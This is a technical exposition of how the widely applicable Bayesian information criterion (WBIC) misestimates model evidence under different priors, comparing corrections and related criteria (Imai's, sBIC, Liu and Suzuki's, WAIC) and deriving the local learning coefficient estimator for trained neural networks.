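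A prior this tight also removes the complexity penalty from the comparison between the models. It fixes each model near its own best fit, so adding a predictor can only help. The weak prior favoured the smaller model by 14 to 1, but the tight prior favours the larger by 4 to 1. *Prior based Bayesian information criterion* (2019) objects even to much looser priors with the same centre, because they use the data twice.

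The pine prior has another problem. Its printed precision for the intercept is 3,528, in units where one observation supplies 1. The published results don't fit that precision, but they do fit a prior worth 84 observations, twice the size of the data set. An exact calculation with that prior reproduces all four pine values in the lower half of the table to about 0.01. So the prior on the line is much too tight, but it doesn't cause the underestimate.

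The cause is the prior on the noise, which acts as one extra observation with a squared error of 9.7 million. That is close to the average square of the strengths, whereas the average squared deviation from the fitted line is only about 0.1 million. For the density model, the squared errors of the 42 real specimens total 4.5 million, so the extra observation outweighs them by about two to one. In the tempered posterior, the real data count for about a quarter as much, and the ratio rises to about eight to one. The typical noise variance is then about 0.9 million, compared with 0.3 million in the ordinary posterior, and the average loss rises above the free energy.

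If we correct only the noise guess and keep the tight prior on the line, the errors change from −3.8 and −4.6 to about +0.2 for both models. With a prior that really is worth one observation for both the line and the noise, the errors are about +0.6.

The claim about informative priors holds only in a narrower form. When the prior carries one observation's worth of information and is centred on the data, WBIC overestimates the evidence slightly, by 0.15 log units for the normal mean at 50 data points, 0.2 for the diabetes model and 0.6 for pine. This accuracy is partly expected, because WBIC converges to BIC in a regular model, and BIC is nearly exact under this kind of prior. An informative prior that is wrong can make WBIC too high or too low. For mixtures, Friel and colleagues say only that the results under such priors were very similar to those for the normal mean.

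### A model that grows with the data

In all these models the number of parameters stays fixed as data accumulate. Mononen (2014), in *A case study of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, examined Gaussian process regression, where the number grows because each new data point adds an unknown function value. The model treats these values as jointly normal, with strong correlations between nearby points. If the noise is normal and a few settings such as the noise level are held fixed, both the free energy and WBIC have exact formulas, so any difference between them is not due to sampling.

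Mononen generated data from two polynomial surfaces and averaged over 50 data sets for each setting. The best inverse temperature did not settle on 1/log n as the data grew, and it differed between the surfaces. The noise level mattered at least as much as the sample size. With little noise, WBIC overestimated the evidence by tens of log units. As the noise increased, this became an underestimate of several units, which shrank once the noise overwhelmed the signal. For most settings the error was nearly all bias, since it varied little between data sets.

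In a simplified case where the function values are unrelated to one another and we ignore the terms that depend on the observed values, Mononen's best inverse temperature is 1/log(1 + r) − 1/r, where r is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. This is the formula for t* in the normal-mean model with nv replaced by r. The n drops out because each function value has only its own observation, whereas in the normal-mean model more data improve the estimate of a single mean. When the noise has a twentieth of the signal's standard deviation, the best value is 0.16, and when the two standard deviations are equal, it is 0.44. For 150 data points, WBIC would use 0.20 in both cases.

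The failure also appears in real data. Mononen took 11 measured properties of white wines and predicted each from the other ten, using 20 random samples of 75 wines and 20 of 400. Where the other properties predicted the target almost perfectly, WBIC's errors reached hundreds of log units, and the larger samples did not reduce them. Watanabe's theorem concerns a fixed model with growing data, so these results do not refute it. But they give reason for caution about models with comparable numbers of parameters and data points, which include many neural networks.

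### Differences between models

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidences, so any error that the models share cancels. Both pine regressions have three parameters, the same prior and the same 42 strengths. Their errors under the weak prior are almost equal, so the errors nearly cancel. The true Bayes factor in favour of adjusted density is 4,554, and Friel and colleagues report an average of 4,469 from WBIC, although each evidence was too large by a factor of six.

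That agreement is somewhat lucky. The average WBIC values in the table imply a Bayes factor of about 4,890, and the average of the ratios cannot be smaller than that if both sets of figures come from the same runs. Imai's values imply 6,400, and exact calculation of WBIC gives about 4,400. WBIC's own error almost entirely cancels, and the remaining error comes mostly from noise and inconsistency in the samplers. All of these values would lead to the same choice of model.

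In the diabetes regression, the models have different numbers of coefficients, and the cancellation is only partial. The table compares WBIC with other methods that Friel and colleagues ran. The errors are for the smaller model and are measured from Chib and Jeliazkov's value. The Bayes factors favour the smaller model.

| Method | Error | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chib and Jeliazkov | 0 (reference) | 13.9 |
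| Annealed importance sampling | −0.1 | 34 |
| Nested sampling | 0.6 | 75 |
| Many temperatures | −3.7 | 24 |
| WBIC | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Harmonic mean | −22 | 488 |

A long run of a sampler that jumps between the two models gave a Bayes factor of 13.96, so the reference value looks sound. WBIC's estimate of the evidence is the second worst in the table, but its Bayes factor is the closest to the reference. Nested sampling's estimate of the evidence is ten times closer than WBIC's, but its Bayes factor is off by a factor of five because its errors are mostly random and the two models do not share them. WBIC also has some random error. The standard error of its Bayes factor was 6.5, and its average log evidence values imply a Bayes factor of 7.4.

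The part of the error that does not cancel favours the larger model. Including age added 0.63 to the error, so WBIC understated the evidence for leaving it out. It is also possible for none of the error to cancel. For example, given 50 data points whose sample mean is exactly zero, we can compare a model that fixes the mean at zero with one that gives it a prior variance of 100. WBIC makes no error for the fixed model, which has no parameters, so the other model's error of 2.30 remains in full. The true Bayes factor for the simpler model is 71, but WBIC gives 7. If we widen the prior variance to 1,000, the true value rises to 224 and WBIC still gives 7.

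This bears on a dispute about choosing the rank of a regression. Drton and Plummer compared WBIC with their modified BIC, sBIC, on simulated data with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5, using 200 data sets at each sample size. At 300 data points, sBIC found the right rank in the vast majority of cases, while ordinary BIC almost always chose 3 or 4. WBIC's choices were more scattered. Imai, in the paper on estimating λ, also found that WBIC did worse than sBIC with 10, 20 and 50 data points. Watanabe's perfect score came from a smaller problem with 500 data points.

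In their published comment *Discussion of "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"*, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016) noted that Drton and Plummer had not explained WBIC's poorer performance. They offered their mixture plots as a complement, showing that WBIC tends to overestimate the evidence, most clearly when there are few data. They added that its performance can be sensitive to the prior, as in Bayesian model choice generally. The comment contains no new experiment and does not establish whether sBIC also overestimates the evidence of mixtures.

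Overestimation affects the choice of rank only if the error differs between ranks. Here it does, because each extra rank adds parameters, and Drton and Plummer gave every weight a prior standard deviation of 10, taken from Watanabe's code, which is extremely vague for coefficients as small as theirs. They say a better prior would certainly have improved WBIC's choices. But a bias towards large models should push the chosen rank upwards, and they report greater scatter. Sampling noise is at least as likely a cause as the prior, since their chains took only 10,000 steps through a space of 125 weights for the rank 5 model.

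## Why WBIC overestimates, and what corrections achieve

WBIC and the free energy agree in the two terms that grow fastest with the data, but they can differ in the rest:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

WBIC = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n + Uₙ √(λ log n / 2) + Cₙ

When the multiplicity m is 1 and the parity is odd, the third terms vanish and WBIC's error is Rₙ − Cₙ. Both Rₙ and Cₙ stay bounded as the sample grows, but more data need not shrink the error. Watanabe proved that Rₙ converges in distribution to a random variable, but did not show how large that variable is. In regular models, a Gaussian approximation gives its value. For singular models, Drton and Plummer know of no successful calculation in a statistically relevant case. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) calls the precise behaviour of the evidence highly non-trivial to find, and *A note on the learning coefficient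 of exceptional singularities* (2026) still states the expansion with an unspecified bounded remainder.

### The width of the prior

Rₙ includes a contribution from the prior. The normal-mean model shows how large this contribution is, because every quantity in it can be computed exactly. The table uses 50 data points whose sample mean equals the prior mean, and gives each penalty as the amount above the minimum of n Lₙ.

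| Prior variance v | Exact penalty | WBIC's penalty | Error | ½ log v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.81 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 1.94 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 4.26 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.41 | 1.96 | 3.45 | 3.45 |

The error approaches ½ log v because the free energy grows with the width of the prior while WBIC hardly changes. At inverse temperature 1/log n, 50 data points count as about 13 observations, and a prior with variance 10 counts as a tenth of one. The data therefore determine the sampled means almost entirely, and widening the prior further barely moves them.

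Widening the prior raises the average loss mainly at inverse temperatures below β = 1/log n, where WBIC takes no samples. When v goes from 1 to 1,000, the area under the curve of average loss grows by 3.44, and 3.42 of that increase lies below 1/log n.

For any regular model with plenty of data, the Gaussian approximation gives

Fₙ ≈ BIC − log φ(ŵ) + ½ log det I(ŵ) − (d/2) log 2π

where φ(ŵ) is the prior density at the best fit and I is the Fisher information of one observation. WBIC converges to BIC, so the other three terms are its error. They add up to zero if the prior is normal, centred on ŵ, with covariance I⁻¹, which is the unit information prior. If the prior's variance is v times as large in every direction, they add up to (d/2) log v. With ten parameters and v = 100, WBIC would overestimate the evidence by 23 log units.

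WBIC tends to overestimate the evidence because modellers usually choose priors that are less informative than a single observation. It underestimates the evidence when the prior is tighter than that and centred near the true parameter value. With a prior variance of v = 0.1 and a thousand data points, for example, WBIC's penalty is 3.23 and the exact penalty is 2.31.

The prior's width also affects WBIC's error in singular models. In the two-weight network with true slope zero, WBIC was 0.53 too high at a thousand data points. Widening the uniform prior on each weight to between −10 and 10 doesn't change the model, the data or λ, but it raises the exact penalty from 1.82 to 5.67. WBIC's penalty rises only from 2.35 to 3.01, so WBIC becomes 2.66 too low.

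### A prior in the wrong place

If the prior mean m differs from the sample mean x̄, the free energy of the normal-mean model includes a penalty that approaches (x̄ − m)²/2v as the sample grows. The corresponding penalty in WBIC goes to zero, because the tempered likelihood eventually outweighs the prior and the sampled means converge to x̄.

With less data, the error can have the opposite sign, for example when the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is off by 1.

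| Data points | Exact excess over minimum loss | WBIC's excess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9 | 19.9 | −3.0 |
| 1,000 | 46.7 | 85.5 | −38.8 |
| 10,000 | 51.8 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 54.6 | 7.9 | 46.8 |

This prior counts as 100 observations. At WBIC's temperature, a thousand data points count as only 145, so the prior keeps the sampled means well short of the data. They therefore fit badly, which makes WBIC too high. A million data points count as about 72,000, and the prior has almost no effect on WBIC. WBIC underestimates the evidence in the second row and overestimates it in the last, so either row alone would give a misleading picture of its error.

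### Priors that change the learning coefficient

The exact definition of λ weights the volume of low-loss parameters by the prior. As long as the prior density stays positive and bounded near the best parameters, widening or shifting the prior changes only the constant, not the exponent λ. A prior that is zero at the best parameters can change λ.

The best-known exception is Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The density is zero where the model is degenerate, because the matrix is not invertible there. Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, states that λ is at most d/2 if the model contains the true distribution and the prior is positive at some parameter that produces it. The paper also states that λ is at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior, a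 bound that goes back to Theorem 7.4 of Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

In the earlier model, the data are normal with mean b² and the true mean is zero. The excess loss is b⁴/2, so it stays below ε when |b| is below (2ε)^(1/4). A flat prior on b gives this interval a probability proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The Fisher information is 4b², so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |b|. This prior gives the same interval a probability proportional to ε^(1/2), which raises λ to 1/2, the value for a regular model with one parameter. At a thousand data points, the penalty λ log n doubles from 1.73 to 3.45. WBIC reflects this change to leading order because its average uses the same prior.

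Watanabe concludes that a positive prior gives singular models a light penalty, which helps prediction but makes it harder to identify the smallest true model. To identify that model, Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior, provided that one of the candidate models is true. But Jeffreys' prior does not exist for many neural networks. In the two-weight network, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero for every choice of weights, so the prior's density would be zero everywhere.

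Less extreme priors can also change λ. Drton and Plummer discuss latent class analysis, which explains answers to yes-or-no questions by sorting people into hidden classes. With eight questions, each class beyond the true number adds at most ½ to their bound on λ if the prior on class sizes is flat, and at most 2 if the prior strongly discourages empty classes. BIC, which counts parameters, would add 4½ per class.

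### Imai's correction

Imai looked for the cause of the overestimate in WBIC's constant, Cₙ, and derived the average of Cₙ from two theorems in Watanabe's book.

Write the excess training loss at w, n Lₙ(w) − n Lₙ(w₀), as nK(w) − D(w). Here K(w) is the excess expected loss and D(w) is sampling noise, the amount by which this particular data set makes w look better than it is. At any fixed w, D(w) averages to zero over data sets. But the tempered posterior gives more weight to parameters that happen to fit the sample, so under it D(w) averages to something positive. Since D is approximately Gaussian for large n, this average can be calculated. It is β times the expected sum, over the data points, of the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w). Half of it is the singular fluctuation:

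ν(β) = the limit of (β/2) · E[ Σ Var_β(log p(Xᵢ|w)) ] as n grows

The same preference for lucky parameters also raises their expected loss, so nK(w) averages λ/β + ν(β) instead of λ/β. Subtracting 2ν(β) for the noise leaves λ/β − ν(β), and with β = 1/log n,

E[WBIC] = E[n Lₙ(w₀)] + λ log n − ν(1/log n) + a term that tends to zero

A variance cannot be negative, so WBIC lies on average below the two leading terms of the free energy. Imai's correction adds an estimate of ν to WBIC. This estimate is half of β times the summed variances, computed from the same chain as WBIC. Imai points out that proving WBIC overestimates the evidence itself would also require knowing the multiplicity and the constant Rₙ, both hard to find.

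He tested the correction in his mixture and pine experiments. The results, converted to free energies, are:

| Model | Free energy | WBIC | Error | Corrected WBIC | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 50 points | 74.32 | 73.36 | 0.96 | 73.90 | 0.42 |
| Mixture, 200 points | 288.84 | 287.81 | 1.03 | 288.40 | 0.44 |
| Pine, density | 310.13 | 308.09 | 2.04 | 310.10 | 0.03 |
| Pine, adjusted density | 301.70 | 299.33 | 2.38 | 300.83 | 0.87 |

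The correction removes somewhat more than half of the error for the mixtures and nearly all of it for the first pine model. It also makes the mixture estimates vary slightly more between data sets.

### Why the correction works, when it does

The exact free energy contains the same kind of term. In the normal-mean model with true mean θ₀, n Lₙ(x̄) is on average ½ below n Lₙ(θ₀). Both the free energy and WBIC equal n Lₙ(x̄) plus a penalty, so both contain this −½, and it cancels from the difference between them. The singular fluctuation is also ½ here, so adding it to WBIC cancels a −½ that the free energy still contains.

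More generally, integrating Imai's expansion over β from 0 to 1 shows that the free energy contains minus the average of ν(β) over that range, while WBIC contains −ν(1/log n). In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν is d/2 at every fixed positive β, so the two terms are equal. In a singular model, ν can vary with β, and this term causes an error in WBIC only to the extent that ν(1/log n) differs from the average.

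What the correction actually offsets is the prior's width. In the normal-mean model with 50 data points and a sample variance of 1, it changes the errors as follows:

| Prior variance v | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 2.94 |

The correction is about ½ in every row, whatever the prior. At v = 1, where WBIC was nearly right, the correction doubles the size of the error. With plenty of data, it helps only if v is above about 1.65, and it is exact only at v = e, about 2.7. In the diabetes regression under the weak prior, the five coefficients should give a correction of about 2.5, which would reduce the error from 5.7 to about 3.2. The correction can only raise WBIC, so it does not help in models where WBIC is already too high, such as the two-weight network with narrow priors.

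Correcting each model's evidence estimate can also make a comparison between models less accurate. Imai's corrected pine values imply a Bayes factor of about 10,600, which is further from the true value of 4,554 than the 6,400 implied by his uncorrected values. The estimated corrections were 2.01 for one model and 1.51 for the other, which widened the difference between the two models' errors.

Hayashi and colleagues also point out that Imai's result concerns averages over data sets. For a single data set, a random quantity replaces ν. Nobody can compute this quantity from the data and the model, and in models with even parity its size grows like √log n.

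The correction would be practical for a large network. It requires the log likelihood of each data point at each sampled setting of the weights, which takes extra forward passes but no gradients, and a random subset of the data could be used instead of the full dataset. But the correction does not depend on the prior's width, so it cannot fix an evidence estimate whose main error comes from that width.

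### sBIC, which needs λ in advance

Drton and Plummer's modified criterion, sBIC, avoids sampling. If we knew the true distribution, we could look up λ and m and approximate a model's evidence by its best-fit likelihood times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). But λ depends on which smaller model, if any, already contains the truth, and we are comparing the models to find that out. sBIC therefore averages over the possibilities, weighting each by the approximate evidence of the corresponding smaller model.

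For one normal distribution against a mixture of two, with known variance, the calculation is short. Let Z₁ be the approximate evidence of the single normal, which has λ = 1/2. The mixture has two candidate approximations: A, with λ = 3/4, in case the truth is a single normal, and B, with λ = 3/2, in case it is a genuine mixture. The mixture's evidence Z₂ then solves

Z₂ = (Z₁A + Z₂B) / (Z₁ + Z₂)

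This is a quadratic equation with one positive solution. With 200 data points, BIC's penalty for the mixture is 7.95. If the second component improves the log likelihood by only 1, sBIC's penalty is 4.36, close to the 3.97 that is correct when the data come from a single normal. If it improves the log likelihood by 10, the penalty is 7.65. With more than two models, sBIC solves one such equation for each model, starting from the smallest.

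In Drton and Plummer's tests, sBIC came closer than BIC to a full Bayesian analysis. One test used 143 changes in the exchange rates of six currencies, for which earlier sampling had put the probability of a model with two hidden factors at 0.88 under one prior and 0.98 under another. BIC overstated the probability of two factors, and sBIC was closer to the sampled values. On a standard set of galaxy data, BIC was high for mixtures of three to five components and fell quickly for larger ones. sBIC was highest at six components, and its spread over larger models was closer to that of the Bayesian analysis.

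sBIC's difference from the log evidence is again only bounded, and the prior enters it only through λ and m. In regular models sBIC is BIC. In the normal-mean example its penalty is therefore 1.96 in every row of the first table, and under vague priors it misses by the same ½ log v as WBIC. Friel and colleagues asked whether sBIC might avoid WBIC's overconfident evidence for mixtures. When the components are well separated and the mixture behaves like a regular model, it should not.

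sBIC requires the highest likelihood each model can reach, and λ and m for each pair of a model and a smaller model inside it. Upper bounds on λ can be enough, because the criterion still finds the smallest true model in large samples if the values used increase with model size in the right way. The neural networks on Hirose's list of models with known λ are three-layer networks with identity, hyperbolic tangent or Swish units. sBIC cannot be used for a large modern network, because nobody knows these coefficients and training is not guaranteed to reach the highest likelihood.

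### Liu and Suzuki's criterion

Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, combine parts of both methods. Their criterion, LS, is

LS = n Tₙ + λ log n

Tₙ is the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, which averages p(x|w) over the ordinary posterior before taking the logarithm. It replaces sBIC's best-fit likelihood, which may not exist or may be hard to find in a singular model. If λ is unknown, it can be estimated by computing WBIC's average at two temperatures and dividing the difference between the averages by the difference in 1/β.

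They argue that LS is better than WBIC when λ is known, because the error of LS stays bounded while WBIC's can grow like √log n. This advantage holds only for models with even parity, which excludes regular models and reduced rank regression, one of their two test cases. When λ is unknown, the error in estimating it is multiplied by log n, which puts a √log n term back into LS. LS converges to BIC in a regular model that contains the truth, so like BIC, it does not account for the width of the prior.

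They leave comparing LS with the exact evidence for future work. They describe WBIC as unstable because its value depends on a constant β₀ in the inverse temperature β₀/log n. But WBIC by definition uses β₀ = 1, and at that value it selected the right number of components in both of their mixture examples. It failed at β₀ = 10.

The reported values of LS and WBIC also differ too much for two approximations to the same free energy. At the correct model, WBIC is about twice LS with two true components (688 and 350) and about three times LS with three (2,247 and 763). Multiplying the fit term in LS by the number of components brings the two criteria within about ten units of each other, so the calculation of LS probably counted the data from only one component. The mixture results are therefore weak evidence for LS.

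For a large network, LS would need samples from both the ordinary posterior and tempered ones, and λ would still have to come from WBIC's averages. LS takes more computation than WBIC and removes none of the most important errors.

### The equation linking WAIC and WBIC

Hayashi and colleagues do not try to correct the evidence. They relate WBIC to WAIC, the criterion for loss on new data, where WAIC is the training loss Tₙ plus the summed posterior variances of the log likelihoods divided by n. On average, n times WAIC is n L(w₀) + λ, where L is the expected loss. Combining this with Imai's expansion of WBIC gives

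n E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n) + a term that tends to zero

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν are both d/2, so the equation replaces BIC's penalty of (d/2) log n with d, the penalty in AIC, Akaike's older criterion for prediction.

If we estimate λ from WBIC's samples, the equation multiplies any error in the estimate by log n − 1. With a million data points, an error of 0.1 in λ shifts the result by 1.3, which is more than AIC's penalty for one parameter. Hayashi and colleagues report no experiments.

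They also suggest a test for overfitting in neural networks. Subtracting the estimated λ log n from WBIC and dividing by n should give the training loss at w₀, the best parameter for the whole population. A trained network with a lower training loss may have fitted noise. But their estimate drops the random term whose average is ν. In a regular model with plenty of data, WBIC minus (d/2) log n is n times the training loss at ŵ, the best fit to the sample, not at w₀. A network trained to ŵ would therefore show no gap, however much noise it had fitted.

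For large networks, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data, could in principle supply the samples for this equation. Hayashi and colleagues describe its practical implementation and convergence in this setting as open problems.

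## How WBIC becomes an estimator for one trained network

Lau and colleagues turn WBIC into a measurement of a single trained network by restricting the evidence integral to the area around the trained weights, solving the resulting expansion for λ, and then replacing the parts that can't be computed.

### The local learning coefficient

Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss L(w), and let B be a closed ball around w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of B where the loss is within ε of L(w*). The LLC, λ(w*), is the exponent in the volume law for this V(ε), and m(w*) is the local multiplicity. If m(w*) = 1, halving a small ε shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ(w*), so it takes λ(w*) more bits to specify the low-loss region.

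The coefficient can depend on the size of the ball. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, every point on either axis is a minimum. Around the point (0, ½), a ball of radius less than ½ contains only minima on the w₂ axis, where the loss rises as the square of w₁, and the coefficient is 1/2. A larger ball also reaches the w₁ axis, where the loss rises as the fourth power of w₂, and the coefficient falls to 1/4. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball can never raise the coefficient, because a region's coefficient is the smallest found at any of its minima. Lau and colleagues therefore add the condition that w* must be at least as degenerate as any equally good point in the ball when they connect the LLC to the free energy.

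### From the local free energy to a formula

The local free energy is minus the logarithm of the evidence integral taken over the ball B alone:

Fₙ(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Watanabe's expansion applies to it under the same kind of conditions as for the whole parameter space. Keeping only its two leading terms, n Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n, and solving for λ(w*) gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealised estimator:

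(Fₙ(B) − n Lₙ(w*)) / log n

Computing this would require evaluating an evidence integral for a neural network, and keeping the sampler inside a ball would make that harder. Lau and colleagues make two replacements.

First, a localising prior replaces the ball. This prior is a Gaussian centred on w*, with density proportional to exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), and a larger γ keeps the weights closer to w*. In a gradient-based sampler, the prior acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its trained value, so there is no boundary to enforce.

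Second, they replace the free energy under this prior with a local WBIC, the average of n Lₙ(w) over the localised tempered posterior

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n

Subtracting the baseline loss n Lₙ(w*) and dividing by log n, which is the same as multiplying by β, gives the LLC estimate:

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

This formula measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights are sampled from the localised tempered posterior around w*. If the weights can move far from w* without raising the loss much, the estimate is low.

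The formula came from the free energy argument but doesn't depend on it. When the multiplicity is 1, the excess loss averages λ/β, so multiplying that average by β gives λ at any temperature where the volume law holds. Setting β to exactly 1/log n matters for matching the free energy, but other values can also work for estimating λ. Later papers such as *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) list β as a setting to choose, alongside γ.

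### Two losses with one weight

Suppose the network has one weight, the excess loss is wᵖ for an even power p, and there is no localising prior and no sampling noise. Write t for nβ. The tempered posterior is then proportional to exp(−t wᵖ), and integration by parts gives

∫ exp(−t wᵖ) dw = p t ∫ wᵖ exp(−t wᵖ) dw

Dividing both sides by the integral on the left gives t E[wᵖ] = 1/p. The formula therefore returns exactly the true coefficients, 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, for any n and β.

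With a thousand data points, t is 145. The root-mean-square value of w is 0.059 for the loss w² and 0.168 for w⁴, so the weight moves almost three times as far under w⁴. But the average loss is half as large, 0.0017 compared with 0.0035.

Steepness has no effect here, so the loss 100w² also gives 1/2, because the weight moves a tenth as far. A flat prior over the whole line is improper, meaning that it doesn't integrate to one, but this doesn't matter either, because the average loss still has a definite value even though the evidence doesn't.

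A localising prior lowers the answer. For the loss ½μw², where μ is the curvature, the estimate becomes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A direction with nβμ much larger than γ contributes nearly 1/2, and one with nβμ much smaller than γ contributes almost nothing. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that the sum over all directions is half of what MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

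### The sampling algorithm

For a large network, even one gradient over the full data set takes a lot of computation. Lau and colleagues therefore use SGLD, which changes the weights at each step by

Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

Here L_batch is the average loss on a small random batch of data, ε is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε for each weight. The inputs are the trained weights w*, the data set, the loss function, γ, ε, the batch size and the number of steps. The output is one number, found as follows:

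1. Set β to 1/log n and start at w = w*.
2. Draw a batch, and record its average loss at the current weights.
3. Change the weights by Δw, and go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
4. Average the recorded losses and multiply by n. This is the local WBIC.
5. Compute n times the loss of w* on the full data set, subtract it from the local WBIC, and divide by log n.

Step 2 adds almost no computation, because computing the gradient already requires computing the loss. A chain takes about as long as the same number of training steps. Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps for linear networks with up to 100 million weights.

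Because the chain starts at a minimum, its first recorded losses are too low. The published pseudocode averages the loss over every step, but Lau and colleagues recommend discarding the steps before the loss levels off. In their linear-network experiments, they kept only the last 10% of steps.

The step size also causes error. With full gradients and the loss ½μw², a step size of ε makes the chain's stationary variance too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4), where a = nβμ + γ. For the loss w² with a thousand data points and no localising prior, a step size of 0.001 raises the estimate by 8%, and any step size above 0.014 makes the chain diverge. If the steps are too small, the chain stays near its starting point and the estimate is too low.

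With the loss w⁴, the gradient grows faster than the distance from the minimum, so for any step size there is a distance beyond which each step overshoots by more than the last. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, review results showing that SGLD chains can diverge when the gradient grows this way. They also prove that the usual conditions for SGLD to converge fail in linear networks with two or more layers. In the one-weight example, with a step size of 0.001, runaway growth begins at |w| = 2.6, about 16 times the typical distance. A chain that starts at the minimum will essentially never reach that point. This fits their finding that SGLD gives useful local measurements even though no known result guarantees them, a gap they regard as an open theoretical problem. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds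 that convergence is hard to check when the true coefficient is unknown. Its own algorithm for exact values covers only models with two parameters.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

If the sampler stays inside a fixed compact neighbourhood and draws exactly from the tempered posterior, the estimate is asymptotically unbiased as n grows, under the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate for this case. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves a similar result for a loss based on an agent's rewards. There, the estimate converges to the LLC if β goes to zero slowly enough that nβ keeps growing.

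The Gaussian localising prior has weaker support. Lau and colleagues say that Watanabe's proofs can be extended to show that the local WBIC and the free energy under this prior have the same leading terms, n Lₙ(w*) + λ̃(w*) log n, for some coefficient λ̃(w*). They conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, but they don't prove this or identify the conditions. Their evidence is that their experiments so far agree with the conjecture.

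A Gaussian localising prior causes difficulty because it is positive everywhere. For example, the one-weight loss w²(w − 3)⁴ has two equally good minima, with an LLC of 1/2 at w = 0 and 1/4 at w = 3. If training ended at w* = 0 and γ = 1, the prior is 90 times lower at 3 than at 0. This ratio stays fixed, while the quartic minimum's share of the low-loss volume grows with n. At about 1.15 million data points, the two minima have equal probability and the exact average gives 3/8. With more data, the average approaches 1/4. With γ = 10, the minima would reach equal probability only with far more data than any possible data set contains, although the limit is still 1/4.

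*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* argues that the width of the Gaussian affects how fast the estimate converges but not its limit. That is true in this example, but the estimate converges to the coefficient of the wrong minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, states the missing requirement that the localised distribution must also concentrate in the intended region.

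In practice, SGLD would give the right answer here because it would fail to sample the distribution correctly. The loss rises to 16 between the two minima, so at the crossover the tempered posterior density is lower at this peak than at the minima by a factor of about e^1,300,000. A chain that starts at 0 would never reach the other minimum, so its estimate would be close to 1/2.

The conjecture is harder to defend when the other minimum, at distance D from w*, has a loss lower by δ. To keep the exact distribution near w*, γ must be at least about 2nβδ/D², so it must grow in proportion to nβ. The term nβμ/(nβμ + γ) then stays below 1 by an amount that more data do not reduce. In this setting, no choice of γ makes the exact average converge to the LLC at w*, so the estimator depends on the chain staying near its starting point.

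Real uses depart from the theorem in other ways too:

- **The data serve twice.** The theorem concerns a minimum of the expected loss, but in practice w* comes from training on the same data that the sampler uses. In a regular model, the trained minimum has a total loss d/2 lower on average, which raises the estimate by λ/log n compared with one taken at the population minimum. With a million data points, that is 7%. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in linear networks.
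- **Training may stop on a slope.** Cai works out the case where the loss near w* is a straight slope with gradient g. The chain drifts downhill, and the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 145, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.01, this is −2.1, although an LLC cannot be negative. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far the predictions move from those of the trained network, which makes w* an exact minimum by construction. That measures how tightly the weights determine the network's predictions, which need not be the same as how tightly they determine its loss on the data.
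- **The variance condition may fail.** Nobody knows whether Watanabe's condition on the variance of the log likelihood ratio holds for networks trained on real data. Lau and colleagues' tests on linear networks avoid this problem because a network of the same form generated the labels.

### Reparameterisation and flatness

The exact LLC does not depend on the units or coordinates used for the weights. Suppose a change of coordinates is smooth, has a smooth inverse and leaves the loss at corresponding points the same. Near w*, it scales volumes by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume of the low-loss region is therefore between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε), so it shrinks with the same exponent as V(ε).

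The change of variables and its inverse must both be smooth. For example, writing w as v³ turns w² into v⁶ and lowers the coefficient from 1/2 to 1/6. This map is invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero.

Two older measures of flatness lack this invariance. One is the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The other is the average rise in loss after adding Gaussian noise of a fixed width σ to every weight. This second measure comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's error on new data by studying randomly perturbed weights. The table gives exact values for four losses with two weights, using σ = 0.1.

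| Excess loss | LLC | Log determinant of the Hessian | PAC-Bayes flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1.39 | 0.0200 |
| w₁² + 100w₂² | 1 | 5.99 | 1.0100 |
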